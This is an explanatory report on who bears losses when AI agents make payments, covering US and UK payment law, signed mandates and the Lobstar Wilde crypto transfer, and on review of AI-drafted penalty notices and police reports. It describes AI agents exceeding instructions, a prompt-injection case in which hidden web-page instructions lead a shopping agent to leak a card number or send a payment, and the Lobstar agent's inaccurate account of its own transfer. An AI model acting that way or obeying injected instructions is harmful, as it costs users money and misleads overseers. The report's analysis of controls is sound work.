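Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code governs commercial payment orders and wire transfers, and every state has adopted it in nearly the same form, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*. The key section, in the New York State Senate's *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* (2025), makes an order binding on the customer if the customer authorised it or is bound by it under agency law. Even an unauthorised order binds the customer if it passed an agreed security procedure and:

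- the procedure was a commercially reasonable way to protect against unauthorised orders
- the bank proves that it accepted the order in good faith
- the bank proves that it met its obligations under the procedure, and followed any recorded agreement or instruction that restricted which orders it could accept.

A judge decides whether a procedure is commercially reasonable by looking at the customer's stated wishes, the size, type and frequency of its usual payment orders, the alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers use. If a customer refuses a reasonable procedure, chooses a weaker one and expressly agrees in a record to be bound by it, the customer cannot later claim that the weaker one was unreasonable.

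The company in the example would probably have to bear the $9,600 payment. It could argue that it never authorised the agent to pay a bill twice, but that argument fails if the bank followed a reasonable procedure. Under Article 4A, a customer can still avoid liability by proving that the order came neither from someone it had entrusted with payments nor from someone who got in through its own systems. A company that gave the agent its credentials can hardly prove that.

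Under the condition about recorded restrictions, the company could, for example, instruct its bank to reject any order above $5,000 that arrives under the agent's credentials. If the bank then executed an order for $9,600, it could not rely on the security procedure to make the company pay. It would also struggle to argue that the agent had apparent authority, because it knew about the limit. The instruction must reach the bank in time for the bank to act on it, and must not conflict with the recorded agreement between the bank and the company. A spending limit in the agent's own instructions does not have this effect, because the bank never sees it.

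Article 4A also allows the bank and the customer to agree on a procedure for detecting errors, such as holding a payment that looks like a duplicate. If the customer follows the procedure and the bank does not, the customer does not have to pay for an error that the procedure would have caught.

#### Transfers from consumer accounts

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and its implementing rule, Regulation E, protect consumers who pay by debit card or electronic bank transfer. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) summarises the usual limits on a consumer's loss from an unauthorised transfer: $50 if they report it within two days and $500 if they report it within 60 days. Consumers who report later may have no protection. The bank must prove that a transfer was authorised.

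These limits cover only unauthorised transfers, which the rule defines narrowly. Under the definition in BankersOnline's *Part 1005*, someone other than the consumer must have initiated the transfer "without actual authority", and the consumer must have received no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave an access device, such as a card or password, until the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, explains in its official *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* that a consumer who gives someone access and authority is "fully liable" when that person exceeds the authority.

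The association's head of policy, Kelvin Chen, illustrated this with an example, according to the software company Backbase. If someone hands over their payment card and asks for a sandwich, but the other person buys a Tesla, the cardholder cannot ask the bank for the money back. By the same reasoning, a consumer who gives an AI agent their bank login to buy a $30 shirt bears the loss if it buys a $3,000 coat.

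Lawyers disagree about whether the rule applies to software. Goodwin considers the question largely settled. It reads the rule as making customers liable for payments that result from sharing their credentials with a person or an AI agent, unless they had already told the bank to stop the payments or the bank broke its own security procedure. The bankers' association considers it an open question whether authorising an agent counts as furnishing an access device. Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, warns that AI purchases could dramatically increase what banks have to pay.

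Some of the disagreement comes from Regulation E's definitions. A "person" is a human being or an organisation, according to the text on the legal database Lexaris, so a program is not one. If a company runs the agent, the consumer still bears the loss rather than the bank, because the consumer has furnished access to the company, which is a person. If the agent runs on the consumer's own computer, a court could treat it as the consumer's tool and find that the consumer initiated the transfer, which would also leave the consumer with the loss.

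Consumers have a better argument when the agent uses a token, a digital key issued only to the agent. The CFPB's rule defines an access device as a means of access that "may be used by the consumer". A consumer who could never have used the token personally can argue that they did not furnish an access device. The bank would then have to show actual authority for the purchase itself. The bank could reply that the consumer furnished an access device by using their own login to approve the token. That reply seems closer to the rule's purpose, but the wording leaves room for the consumer's argument.

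When fraud is involved, the strength of the consumer's claim to a refund depends on how the criminal used the agent. A transfer counts as unauthorised if someone obtained the access device from the consumer by fraud. Suppose hidden instructions on a web page cause a shopping agent to reveal a debit card number, which a criminal then uses. The consumer has a good claim because the criminal obtained the card number by deception. If the instructions instead cause the agent to send the payment itself, the bank has a stronger case for refusing a refund, because the criminal never obtained the card number and the agent was still using access that the consumer gave it willingly.

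A consumer who wants to stop an agent from making payments should tell the bank as well as the company that provides the agent. Switching the agent off in its app does not notify the bank, so the consumer could still be liable if the agent makes another payment.

#### Credit cards

Regulation Z limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50. Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, use is unauthorised only if the user had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder received no benefit. State or other applicable law determines whether that authority existed. Under the official comments, a cardholder who gives someone their card is liable for the charges when that person exceeds the authority given.

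A cardholder owes nothing, not even the $50, if someone without authority orders goods online using only the details printed on the card. This rule protects victims of theft but does little for a cardholder who gave those details to the agent that placed the order.

Apparent authority can also develop after the purchases begin. In a case on FindLaw, an employee of DBI made charges on the company's American Express card. Everyone agreed that she had no actual or implied authority to make them, but the federal appeals court in Washington held that DBI had created apparent authority by repeatedly paying bills that listed her charges. A company that pays its AI agent's card bill every month without reading it risks the same result.

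Credit cards also give consumers a protection that does not depend on the agent's authority. A cardholder can dispute a charge for goods they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed, and in practice the merchant bears the loss. Cardholders have no such right if they simply dislike the coat the agent chose. Goodwin expects some of them to claim that they never accepted the goods, which would leave merchants bearing those losses too.

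### Regulators and consumer advocates

The CFPB's comments give a family member and a co-worker as examples of people who might exceed their authority, and do not mention software. In January 2026 the bankers' association wrote that federal regulators and most state regulators had issued no specific guidance on agents in consumer payments. That may change, as PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reports that regulators are looking more closely at how banks assign liability for AI agents. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses from AI agents to customers.

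Consumer advocates want Congress to keep and extend existing protections. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), which represents low-income consumers, told members of a House committee in August that consumer law already applies whether or not a company uses AI. It asked them to reject safe harbours for industry and to monitor AI agents closely. In an earlier proposal, the National Consumer Law Center (2025) called for the Electronic Fund Transfer Act to cover wire transfers and consumer crypto payments. It also wanted the Act's error procedures to apply when a consumer gets the amount or the recipient wrong.

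The proposal on mistakes would matter most for AI agents if it also covered mistakes made by the agents, because most of these will probably involve valid access but a wrong amount, item or payee. Banks can fairly object to paying for mistakes by software they did not build and cannot inspect, but the present rules put the loss on consumers, who cannot inspect it either. Consumers can sue the company that runs the agent, but people at the bankers' association's 2025 symposium doubted that many would, because of legal costs and arbitration clauses that block group claims. Requiring that company to reimburse errors, up to a limit, would put the cost on the party best placed to prevent them.

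### The United Kingdom

By default, British law protects consumers more than American law does. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, and a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. A record that someone used the correct credentials is not necessarily enough to prove consent. The regulations also have no equivalent of the American rule that makes a consumer fully liable whenever someone they gave access to goes beyond what the consumer authorised.

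A British consumer whose agent bought the $3,000 coat could therefore argue that they never consented to that payment. The bank could respond that the consumer consented in advance to anything the agent chose, or that handing over a bank login was grossly negligent, in which case the consumer bears the whole loss. The first argument would be weak if the bank knew the consumer had set a clear price limit.

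UK banks must also usually reimburse consumers, up to £85,000, when criminals trick them into sending a bank transfer. That scheme assumes the criminal deceived a person. The think tank RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* argues that regulation has not yet adapted to criminals who deceive the AI agent instead.

Britain does not yet have a binding framework for payments by AI agents, according to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*, although the competition regulator confirmed in March 2026 that consumer law applies to them. The association surveyed 100 finance and risk managers at online retailers. 58 percent believed that agents had already bought from their sites, though fewer than half of that group were certain. Of all those surveyed, 41 percent were very confident about who would be liable.

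The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, plans a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution (PYMNTS, *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance*, 2026). In guidance published in November, the FCA tells firms whose agents move money or arrange borrowing to identify which of those activities need its authorisation (Albu, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, 2026).

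### Signed records of what the user approved

Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a dispute that ordinary records cannot resolve. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The retailer has a valid order from the user's account, the payment service has a valid charge, and the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy. These records are all accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction. The agent may have used a token that the user approved weeks earlier for shopping in general, and the retailer cannot see that this task was different.

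Google's Agent Payments Protocol, launched in September 2025, uses signed records called mandates for purchases made through AI agents. In the launch version, an Intent Mandate records what the user wants and any limits, such as a maximum price or an expiry time. A Cart Mandate records the exact items and price. The user signs the cart if they are present at checkout. Otherwise, the agent relies on the Intent Mandate the user signed earlier. A Payment Mandate shows the card network and the issuing bank that an agent took part.

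The user's device signs the record cryptographically with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that this key signed the record and that the text has not changed since. A signed cart is therefore strong evidence that someone with control of the user's device approved those items at that price, and a signed intent is strong evidence of the limits that applied when the agent began shopping.

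Card networks have added rules of their own. According to Goodwin, Visa requires companies that offer agent payments to:

- register with the network
- verify and authenticate the user's instruction
- enforce controls that match what the user delegated
- keep records of each transaction.

Worldpay, a payment processor, says Mastercard's Agent Pay Acceptance Framework lets merchants accept payments from agents under their existing card agreements. American Express has promised to back purchases its cardholders make through registered agents. That promise is closer to what consumers need than a record-keeping rule, but it is only one company's commitment. Worldpay says there has been no general shift in liability yet. Chargeflow, a dispute-handling firm, says disputes over agents' purchases still use the ordinary Visa and Mastercard categories.

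A signed record cannot settle every dispute over whether the agent exceeded its instructions, because someone first has to turn the user's words into limits that a computer can check. Goodwin describes an agent that books a flight matching every preference the user selected, but with one hour to change planes, clear customs and recheck bags. The signed intent would show that the agent stayed within the price, dates and destination. The user would argue that the ticket obviously had to be usable. Agency law supports the user, because an agent could not reasonably believe that anyone wanted a connection they would probably miss. But a court would have to interpret the instruction to reach that conclusion, and the signature would not help it do so.

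If the agent's software translates the user's instruction wrongly and the user approves it without reading closely, the signature makes it look as if the user agreed to the mistake. Companies can reduce this risk by showing the user the agent's limits in plain words, including what the agent may decide for itself.

An American consumer who proves that an agent exceeded its limits may still not get the money back from the bank. Under Regulation E, a consumer who gives another person access and authority remains liable even if that person exceeds the authority, so this proof would not by itself make the transfer unauthorised. The same evidence would help in a breach of contract claim against the agent's provider. Goodwin notes that following the network rules does not protect a provider from such a claim.

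A bank also cannot enforce limits it has not received. According to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. Fortune's article describes a design in which the limits travel with the transaction and the systems involved check them before each action. For the shirt, the agent could search for 15 minutes but could not buy anything or pass its purchasing power to another agent. A retailer that received those limits would reject the order. The AI AGENT Act, a Senate bill introduced in July 2026, would require certain agents to record their actions in real time, but would not expressly require a chain of evidence linking those records to the retailer's and the payment service's.

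### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

A transfer on the Solana blockchain on 22 February 2026 had none of these protections. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had built an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde and given it a wallet holding about $50,000 in SOL, Solana's currency. He told it to make no mistakes, according to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*. Strangers then created a cryptocurrency named after the agent, LOBSTAR, and gave the agent 5 percent of the supply. The agent began regularly sending small amounts of LOBSTAR to people who begged for money online.

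A user called "treasure David" asked for 4 SOL, then worth about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent sent its entire holding of LOBSTAR tokens, which the crypto news site ChainCatcher reported as 52,439,283.

Reports of the tokens' value differ. *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (Sikder, 2026) gives roughly $250,000 at the time of the transfer, while *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (OECD, 2026) gives $441,000. The gap may come partly from timing, since ForkLog, another crypto news site, valued the tokens at about $250,000 when the agent sent them and $440,000 after the price had risen. The recipient sold them within about fifteen minutes for around $40,000, because there were too few buyers to take that many tokens without the price collapsing.

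#### Two explanations and a suspicion

In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash, writing as pashpashpash, blamed the loss on the agent's missing memory. The agent's session had crashed because a software tool's name exceeded a 200-character limit. Pash started a new session and told the agent to read its old conversations. The agent relearned its habit of giving tokens to beggars, but not that it already owned about 52 million tokens. It bought roughly $300 worth for treasure David, checked its balance only afterward, and assumed the wallet held only what it had just bought.

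A user on X called Branch suggested instead that the agent made a numerical error. In Branch's explanation, the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, but misread a raw response from the software it used and sent a thousand times as many. This roughly fits the reported valuations, which put 52,439 tokens at between $250 and $441, since the request was for about $320.

Neither explanation is complete. If the agent had multiplied the intended gift by a thousand, the result would have matched its whole balance only by coincidence. Pash's account explains why the agent sent its entire balance, but not why it believed that $300 had bought 52 million tokens. Both could be true if the agent misread 52,439,283 as 52,439.283 when it checked the wallet. Having forgotten its earlier holding, it would then have assumed that this plausible number was the amount it had just bought. However,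 Pash does not mention a misplaced decimal point, and Branch was reasoning as an outsider.

The agent's account of what happened doesn't help much. It posted that it had tried to send "a beggar four dollars", which matches neither the request nor its usual gifts.

Some traders suspected a publicity stunt. The attention increased trading in LOBSTAR, which earned the agent fees, and by the end of the day the agent's wallet held more than $300,000, according to Pash. This gain is a possible motive, but not evidence that Pash staged the transfer. He said the transfer was not caused by an exploit or a prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack an agent), and the cause remains unsettled.

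#### Limits that would have stopped it

Institutions can choose a control before people agree on what caused an error. The software company Edge & Node points out that the agent had no hard limit on transaction size. Even a $10,000 cap would have allowed its usual gifts, worth $300 to $500, and blocked the mistaken one, worth at least $250,000.

The wallet has to enforce the cap, calculating the value of each transfer from the actual number of tokens in the transaction and a price from an independent source. A cap in the agent's instructions would probably have failed, because the agent's estimate of the transfer's value was about $300. The cap must also cover every asset, since a limit on SOL alone would not have stopped a transfer of LOBSTAR.

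| Control | If the agent forgot its earlier holding | If the agent made a thousandfold error |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 cap that the wallet enforces | Stops the transfer | Stops the transfer |
| $10,000 cap in the agent's instructions | Probably fails | Probably fails |
| Comparing the balance before and after the purchase | Stops it, because the difference is only what the agent bought | Helps if it misread the balance, but not if it entered the wrong amount when sending |
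| One-hour delay on transfers above $10,000 | Works if someone checks and cancels | Works if someone checks and cancels |

Pash himself recommends the before-and-after comparison. It takes little effort, but it catches only one kind of error and relies on the agent to subtract correctly.

A delay works only if the wallet also alerts a person. Pash learned of the transfer because strangers began tagging him online, and they would not have seen it while the wallet was holding it. If nobody answers the alert within the hour, the wallet should cancel the transfer instead of sending it. Applying the delay only to large transfers keeps small gifts instant, whereas delaying every payment to a new recipient would have held up nearly all of this agent's gifts.

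A per-transfer cap does not limit the total an agent can send through repeated payments. Pash had been away from the agent for more than six hours when he found that it had crashed. An agent that instead sent $500 every minute for six hours would make 360 payments and lose $180,000 without exceeding a $500 cap. A daily limit of $2,000 would hold the loss to that amount, or $4,000 if the six hours ran past midnight.

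Keeping only a small amount in an agent's wallet is another common precaution, but it would not have been enough here. Pash put in $50,000, but strangers added tokens with a far higher market value, and the agent gave those away. An agent's wallet should therefore move unexpected deposits to an account the agent cannot use. The equivalents for ordinary money are a separate bank account with a small balance, a card with a low limit, and a restriction recorded with the bank.

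None of these limits would reliably have caught the $9,600 payment to Harlow Supplies, which was only twice the correct amount. A $5,000 cap would have blocked it, but also the payment of a genuine $9,600 bill. A better check for this error is to match each payment against an unpaid invoice before the order goes to the bank. Only $4,800 of the Harlow payment would have matched an invoice.

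## Reviewing AI-drafted police reports, penalty notices and official decisions

A person who receives an AI-drafted penalty notice did not choose to have AI involved and cannot walk away, whereas a company whose AI agent pays the wrong bill chose to use the agent. The recipient also has to act to challenge a wrong penalty, because it usually becomes final once the deadline for an appeal has passed. A customer can usually ignore an unwanted AI-generated offer without being bound by it.

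Enforcement drafts also differ from commercial ones in who can approve them. Almost anyone a company appears to have put in charge can bind it, but a statute names the official who may impose a penalty or cancel a debt. Approval by someone else, or by a well-tested system, may have no legal effect. The text may also become evidence. Prosecutors read a police report when they decide whether to charge someone, and defence lawyers may question the officer about it a year later.

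### From draft to appeal

Suppose a tax office uses a language model to draft penalties for late returns. The model finds that a café owner filed three weeks late and drafts a notice for a $600 penalty. The owner has already written to say that she was in hospital, and the statute lets the tax commissioner waive the penalty for anyone with a reasonable excuse. The draft then has to go through several steps:

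1. **Checking.** An official compares the draft with the file and finds the letter about the hospital, which the draft does not mention.
2. **Adoption.** An official who holds the commissioner's delegated power decides whether the excuse is reasonable. Correct figures and clear wording do not answer that question. The official records the conclusion and the reasons for it.
3. **Issue.** Someone compares the final notice with the recorded conclusion, and the office sends it.
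4. **Notification.** The owner receives the notice, which normally starts the time limit for an appeal. She needs to know the reasons and how to challenge them.
5. **Appeal.** An internal reviewer or a tribunal can often look at the facts again. A court usually considers only whether the decision was lawful, and sends an unlawful one back to the office.

Generated text makes the second step the easiest to skip, because the notice already looks like a decision when it reaches the official.

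### A letter with no decision behind it

An Australian taxpayer received a letter that appeared to settle his tax debt, but the official who sent it had not decided to settle it. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office A$1,156,787.72 in November 2014. About A$335,000 of this was interest for late payment, which his accountant asked the office to cancel in full.

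The statute let the Commissioner of Taxation cancel interest, and the Commissioner had delegated that power to the Deputy Commissioner. Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart, had authority to use it in the Deputy Commissioner's name. Celantano spoke to Pintarich by phone in early December. Celantano noted that Pintarich would pay the tax of A$821,762.75 in full "whilst we consider the remission of general interest charge". Pintarich remembered hearing that if he paid by February it would "all be over and done with". He asked for this in writing so that he could take it to his bank.

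Celantano typed some details into a template for bulk letters, and the system produced and sent a letter that he had not read. It contained the sentence "We agree to accept a lump sum payment of $839,115.43" and called this sum a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. Relying on the letter, the bank lent Pintarich the money, and he paid on 30 January 2015, the due date. The office then told him that it was still considering the interest. In May it refused to cancel most of the interest and demanded another A$344,604.90. A year later, after further requests, it cancelled part of it.

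Pintarich argued that the letter had cancelled the rest of the interest, so the office had no power to decide the matter again. All three appeal judges agreed with him about the letter's natural meaning, but he lost two to one.

Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, the majority, held that a decision to cancel interest needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. They took this test from a refugee case in which the decision-maker had clearly reached a conclusion, and the dispute was about when that conclusion became final. In Pintarich, by contrast, the letter was an outward act, but Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest. He didn't think he could cancel that much, because an internal policy limited officers at his level to A$75,000, although his legal authority had no limit. The majority accepted that he had decided to give Pintarich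 time to pay, but treated that as a separate matter.

#### The dissent

Justice Kerr thought that an official can make a decision without intending its content. For example, if Celantano had dictated a letter and signed it without noticing a typist's mistake, the letter would still have been a decision. Kerr would have asked whether sending the letter was part of the agency's normal work and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. He illustrated the limits of this test with a tax demand issued by a dog catcher, which people can safely disregard.

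Kerr objected that the majority's approach lets an agency disown an official letter by pointing to what its officer was thinking. The bank may have suffered too, since it lent money that it might otherwise have kept. Kerr's approach would not always have held the office to its mistake, because an agency can sometimes treat its own decision as void for a serious legal error. The Deputy Commissioner chose not to argue this.

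The majority acknowledged that the result might seem unfair and might leave people unsure whether they could rely on official letters, but said such cases were unlikely to arise very often. Kerr, who saw automated systems already spreading through government in 2018, doubted this. Language models have strengthened his point because they can add a new concession to any letter they draft, whereas Celantano's template could add only a stock paragraph.

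The majority's test can also help citizens. Someone who receives a penalty notice that no official considered could argue that nobody decided to impose the penalty. But the agency holds the evidence of what happened internally. It can ask its own officer to testify that a generous letter was a mistake, as it did here, while someone challenging a penalty would have to obtain the logs or question an official, who may say they read the notice.

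#### Contract and estoppel

Pintarich might have done better by arguing contract or estoppel, as a customer would against a company. His lawyers did not raise either argument until the judges asked about them at the appeal hearing. The court refused to consider them so late because the Deputy Commissioner might have called different evidence at the trial.

Estoppel would not have been easy to prove. Before Pintarich paid, the office sent him statements on 11 December, 7 January and 14 January that showed his balance still rising. It later cited those statements as a reason for not cancelling all the interest. In many countries, courts are also reluctant to let an official's mistaken promise override a statute. Even so, anyone who relies on a letter like this should raise every available argument at the start.

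Celantano could have prevented the dispute by comparing the letter with his own note, which gave a different sum and left the interest undecided.

### Statutes that adopt a computer's output

Legislatures can remove the need for a person to reach a conclusion. Kerr cited the example of section 66 of Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011, which treats a computer program's decision as the agency's own. Australia's Migration Act 1958 has a similar provision for certain immigration decisions. Lawyers call these deeming provisions because the law treats the official as having made the decision even if no official looked at the case.

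A deeming provision settles whether a decision exists and whose it is. It does not make a wrong decision lawful, and it applies only to specified powers. Even a provision covering interest on tax debts might not have helped Pintarich, because the letter system was filling in a template for an officer who had decided something else, not deciding whether to cancel interest.

These provisions suit some powers better than others. A program can reliably check whether a proposed business name is identical to one on the register. The tax statute in *Pintarich* allowed the Commissioner to cancel interest where special circumstances made doing so "fair and reasonable", which requires a judgement about a particular person's situation. If a legislature deemed a language model's answers to be decisions of that kind, it would adopt every answer the model might give, including opposite answers on the same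 facts.

### When a score counts as the decision

Under European data protection law, an automated output can count as a decision because of how it affects a person, even if a human formally has the last word. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) applied Article 22 to credit scores in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case.

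SCHUFA is a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a person known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. Article 22 would not have applied to the score if the lender's refusal was the only decision, because SCHUFA would then have just supplied information for it.

The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the judges relied on the German court's statement that lenders refuse applicants with poor scores in almost every case. The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection, because the lender often cannot explain a score it did not calculate, and SCHUFA would otherwise have had no duty to explain it under the rules on automated decisions.

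Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so the article protects even people who have never invoked it. It allows exceptions for explicit consent, decisions necessary for a contract and decisions the law authorises with suitable safeguards. The case then went back to the Wiesbaden court, which had to decide whether a German exemption covered credit scoring, according to the law firm Michalsons.

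This case involved a private lender, but the GDPR also covers most public bodies. Suppose a benefits office uses software to score claims for fraud risk, and its officials stop payment almost every time the score is high. A court could treat the score as the decision, even though an official signs each letter. The office would then need to show that one of the exceptions applied.

The ruling did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong. A high rate of agreement does not by itself prove strong reliance, because careful officials should often agree with an accurate score. It would be stronger evidence if officials saw only the score, had a minute for each case, or had to justify their decisions only when they disagreed with the score.

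In *Pintarich*, the Australian court asked whether the tax office had used its power, while the European court was deciding when Article 22 protects people from automated decisions. A notice issued without anyone considering it might therefore not count as a decision under the Australian majority's test but still be a prohibited automated decision under the European rule.

### Michigan's unemployment fraud findings

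From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to make fraud accusations and impose penalties on a large scale. MiDAS predated today's language models. The state later reviewed the cases and published the final results in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

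| How the agency reached the original finding | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer program alone | 40,195 | 85 percent |
| Computer program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44 percent |

News reports often give an error rate of 93 percent, which comes from an earlier stage of the review. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that rate for only some of the cases. The Guardian counted 22,427 of these cases, all decided by the computer. If they are among the 40,195 cases in the final count, the agency reversed about 75 percent of the rest.

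#### Which cases the state reviewed

The final review covered every case from the period in which the agency had imposed a fraud penalty and the person had not appealed. It therefore shows how often those accusations failed, but not the system's error rate across all claimants, most of whom it may have been right not to flag.

Another 4,955 cases, only about 7 percent of all the penalty cases, had already gone through appeals. The review reversed roughly 70 percent of the findings that nobody had appealed, so appeals had caught few of the errors. Some people may not have known about the accusation or understood the notice, and others may have owed too little to make an appeal worthwhile.

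The two reversal rates do not measure how much human review improved the decisions. Nobody assigned cases to investigators at random, so their cases may have been easier or harder than the rest. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes the second group only as cases that later involved agency staff and contact with the claimant, which could mean anything from a brief call to a full investigation.

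#### Why human involvement left so many errors

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that by May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of the fraud cases that involved staff and reversed 47.5 percent, slightly more than the final rate. In 72 percent of those reversals, the original finding had depended on averaging a person's wages over a whole quarter.

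For example, someone might earn $6,500 in the first half of a 13-week quarter, lose their job and then claim benefits. Averaging spreads the wages evenly, at $500 a week, so the person appears to have worked while claiming. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this averaging. An investigator needed the employer's weekly figures to catch the computer's mistake, because repeating the same calculation, however carefully, would have given the same wrong result.

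Not every reversal cleared the person completely. The agency reversed the averaging cases unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which many employers were slow to do, so some of those reversals may reflect missing proof. In most reversals across the whole review, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. A reviewer must therefore check every element of an accusation, since wage records can show an overpayment but are weak evidence of intent.

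The agency stopped issuing automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and gave the task to trained staff. Two years later it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

### Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

The best-known tool for drafting police reports is Draft One, from Axon, which also makes body cameras and Tasers. When an officer stops recording, the camera's audio uploads automatically and software transcribes it. A draft can be ready five minutes after the recording ends, according to Axon's *Draft One User Guide*. According to *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024), to get a draft the officer enters the type of crime, its severity and whether there was an arrest. A language model then turns the transcript into a narrative, which the officer edits and approves.

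A 2025 investigation by the digital rights group EFF found that the model works from what people said, not from the video. It leaves bracketed gaps for details missing from the audio. A sample in Axon's *Study Overview* describes a driver stopped for speeding near a school, with a gap where the officer must explain how they measured the speed. The officer can delete the bracket without filling it in, which leaves the report with little evidence that the driver was speeding.

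Other gaps are harder to see because the draft reads smoothly. A draft generated from audio can miss a suspect's hand moving towards a waistband, because the movement makes no sound. EFF also asks how the model interprets someone who says "yeah" throughout a conversation to show that they are listening. If the draft records one of these as agreement with an accusation, the officer may sign a report containing a confession the person never made.

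Axon offers safeguards, including deliberate errors that the officer must find and a minimum amount of text that the officer must write. The officer also signs an acknowledgement that they have reviewed the draft. According to EFF, Axon told a Colorado police department that a bug had let officers get around the safeguards at least three times.

#### What the evaluations measured

Axon's Draft One made no significant difference to the time officers spent on reports in a randomised trial that Adams and colleagues ran with the police department in Manchester, New Hampshire, in 2024. They assigned 42 officers to use the tool and 43 to write as usual, and timed 755 reports from opening a new template to submission. A wider comparison of 6,084 reports over a full year gave the same result. Axon promoted Draft One partly by quoting an officer who said that colleagues spent 82 percent less time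 on reports.

The trial was large enough to detect a saving of ten minutes on reports that had averaged about 55 minutes, but it could have missed a much smaller saving. It also tested a version built on GPT-4, now an old model. Newer models may write better drafts, but officers would still need time to check them. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after a three-month trial, and EFF reports that their deputy chief blamed the time spent on review.

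Ian Adams said in the Just Science podcast episode *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026) that about half the officers who had used the tool in Manchester nevertheless believed it saved them time. A department that relies on its officers' impressions could therefore pay for time savings it isn't getting.

In two other studies, experts judged the quality of reports without knowing which ones involved AI. Axon's own study compared 59 Draft One narratives with 59 that officers had written alone. Its 24 reviewers scored the Draft One narratives higher for terminology and coherence, and about the same for completeness, neutrality and objectivity. They did not rate accuracy, so the study could not establish Axon's claim that the tool's calibration "ensures that the generated narratives remain factual and reliable".

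In the second study, which Adams and others published in 2026, reviewers did rate accuracy. The 92 reviewers were sergeants or higher, averaging almost 22 years' experience approving reports. They made 354 evaluations of 80 reports, 20 of which involved Draft One, according to the ACLU, a civil liberties group. They rated the AI-assisted reports lower for accuracy, and Adams told the ACLU that the difference was like moving a report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. Ratings of overall quality did not differ reliably. The reviewers approved about 22 percent of the reports in each group and could not tell which ones involved AI.

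The accuracy result is a warning but not strong proof. It rests on only 20 AI-assisted reports, and because the study tested several ratings, at least one was more likely to differ by chance. More importantly, the reviewers judged how accurate the reports seemed. Measuring actual accuracy would require comparing each sentence with the footage and other evidence from the scene, which none of these studies did.

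The supervisors also rated the AI-assisted reports as less complete, as one would expect from a tool that drafts from audio alone. They still approved these reports as often as the others, which is more worrying for a police department. A supervisor's approval may therefore add little protection if the officer has already overlooked an omission.

#### Remembering what the report describes

On the Just Science podcast, Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief, described one of the worst outcomes he could imagine. A year after a homicide, a defence lawyer asks an officer in the witness box about the report, and the officer replies, "I don't know, the AI wrote that, I signed it." That answer would damage the prosecution even if the whole report were true.

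Adams argued on the same podcast that officers remember less when they review a report than when they write one. This is plausible, but the Manchester trial measured time, not memory. Adams suggests that officers start with their own notes, an outline or a spoken account. The model can then organize this material, and the officer edits every sentence. This would take longer than approving a finished draft, but it gives the officer an account, including details the microphone did not pick up, to check the draft against.

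#### What California requires

California regulated these reports through SB 524, which became law on 10 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB524* (2025). Under the California Penal Code's *Penal Code section 13663*, in force since January 2026, police departments and other law enforcement agencies must have a policy covering official reports that AI writes fully or in part. It has four main requirements:

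- **Disclosure.** The report must name each AI program used and state prominently that AI wrote it "either fully or in part".
- **Signature.** The officer who prepared the report must sign to verify that they reviewed it and that the facts in it are true and correct.
- **First draft.** The agency must keep the first AI-generated draft for as long as it keeps the official report.
- **Audit trail.** For the same period, the agency must keep a record of who used the AI and which video and audio footage went into the report.

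Company executives who certify a quarterly report can limit much of what they certify to their own knowledge, but the California wording for police reports has no such limit for facts. A police officer who signs without watching the relevant footage, or at least recalling the event clearly, is vouching for a description they have not checked.

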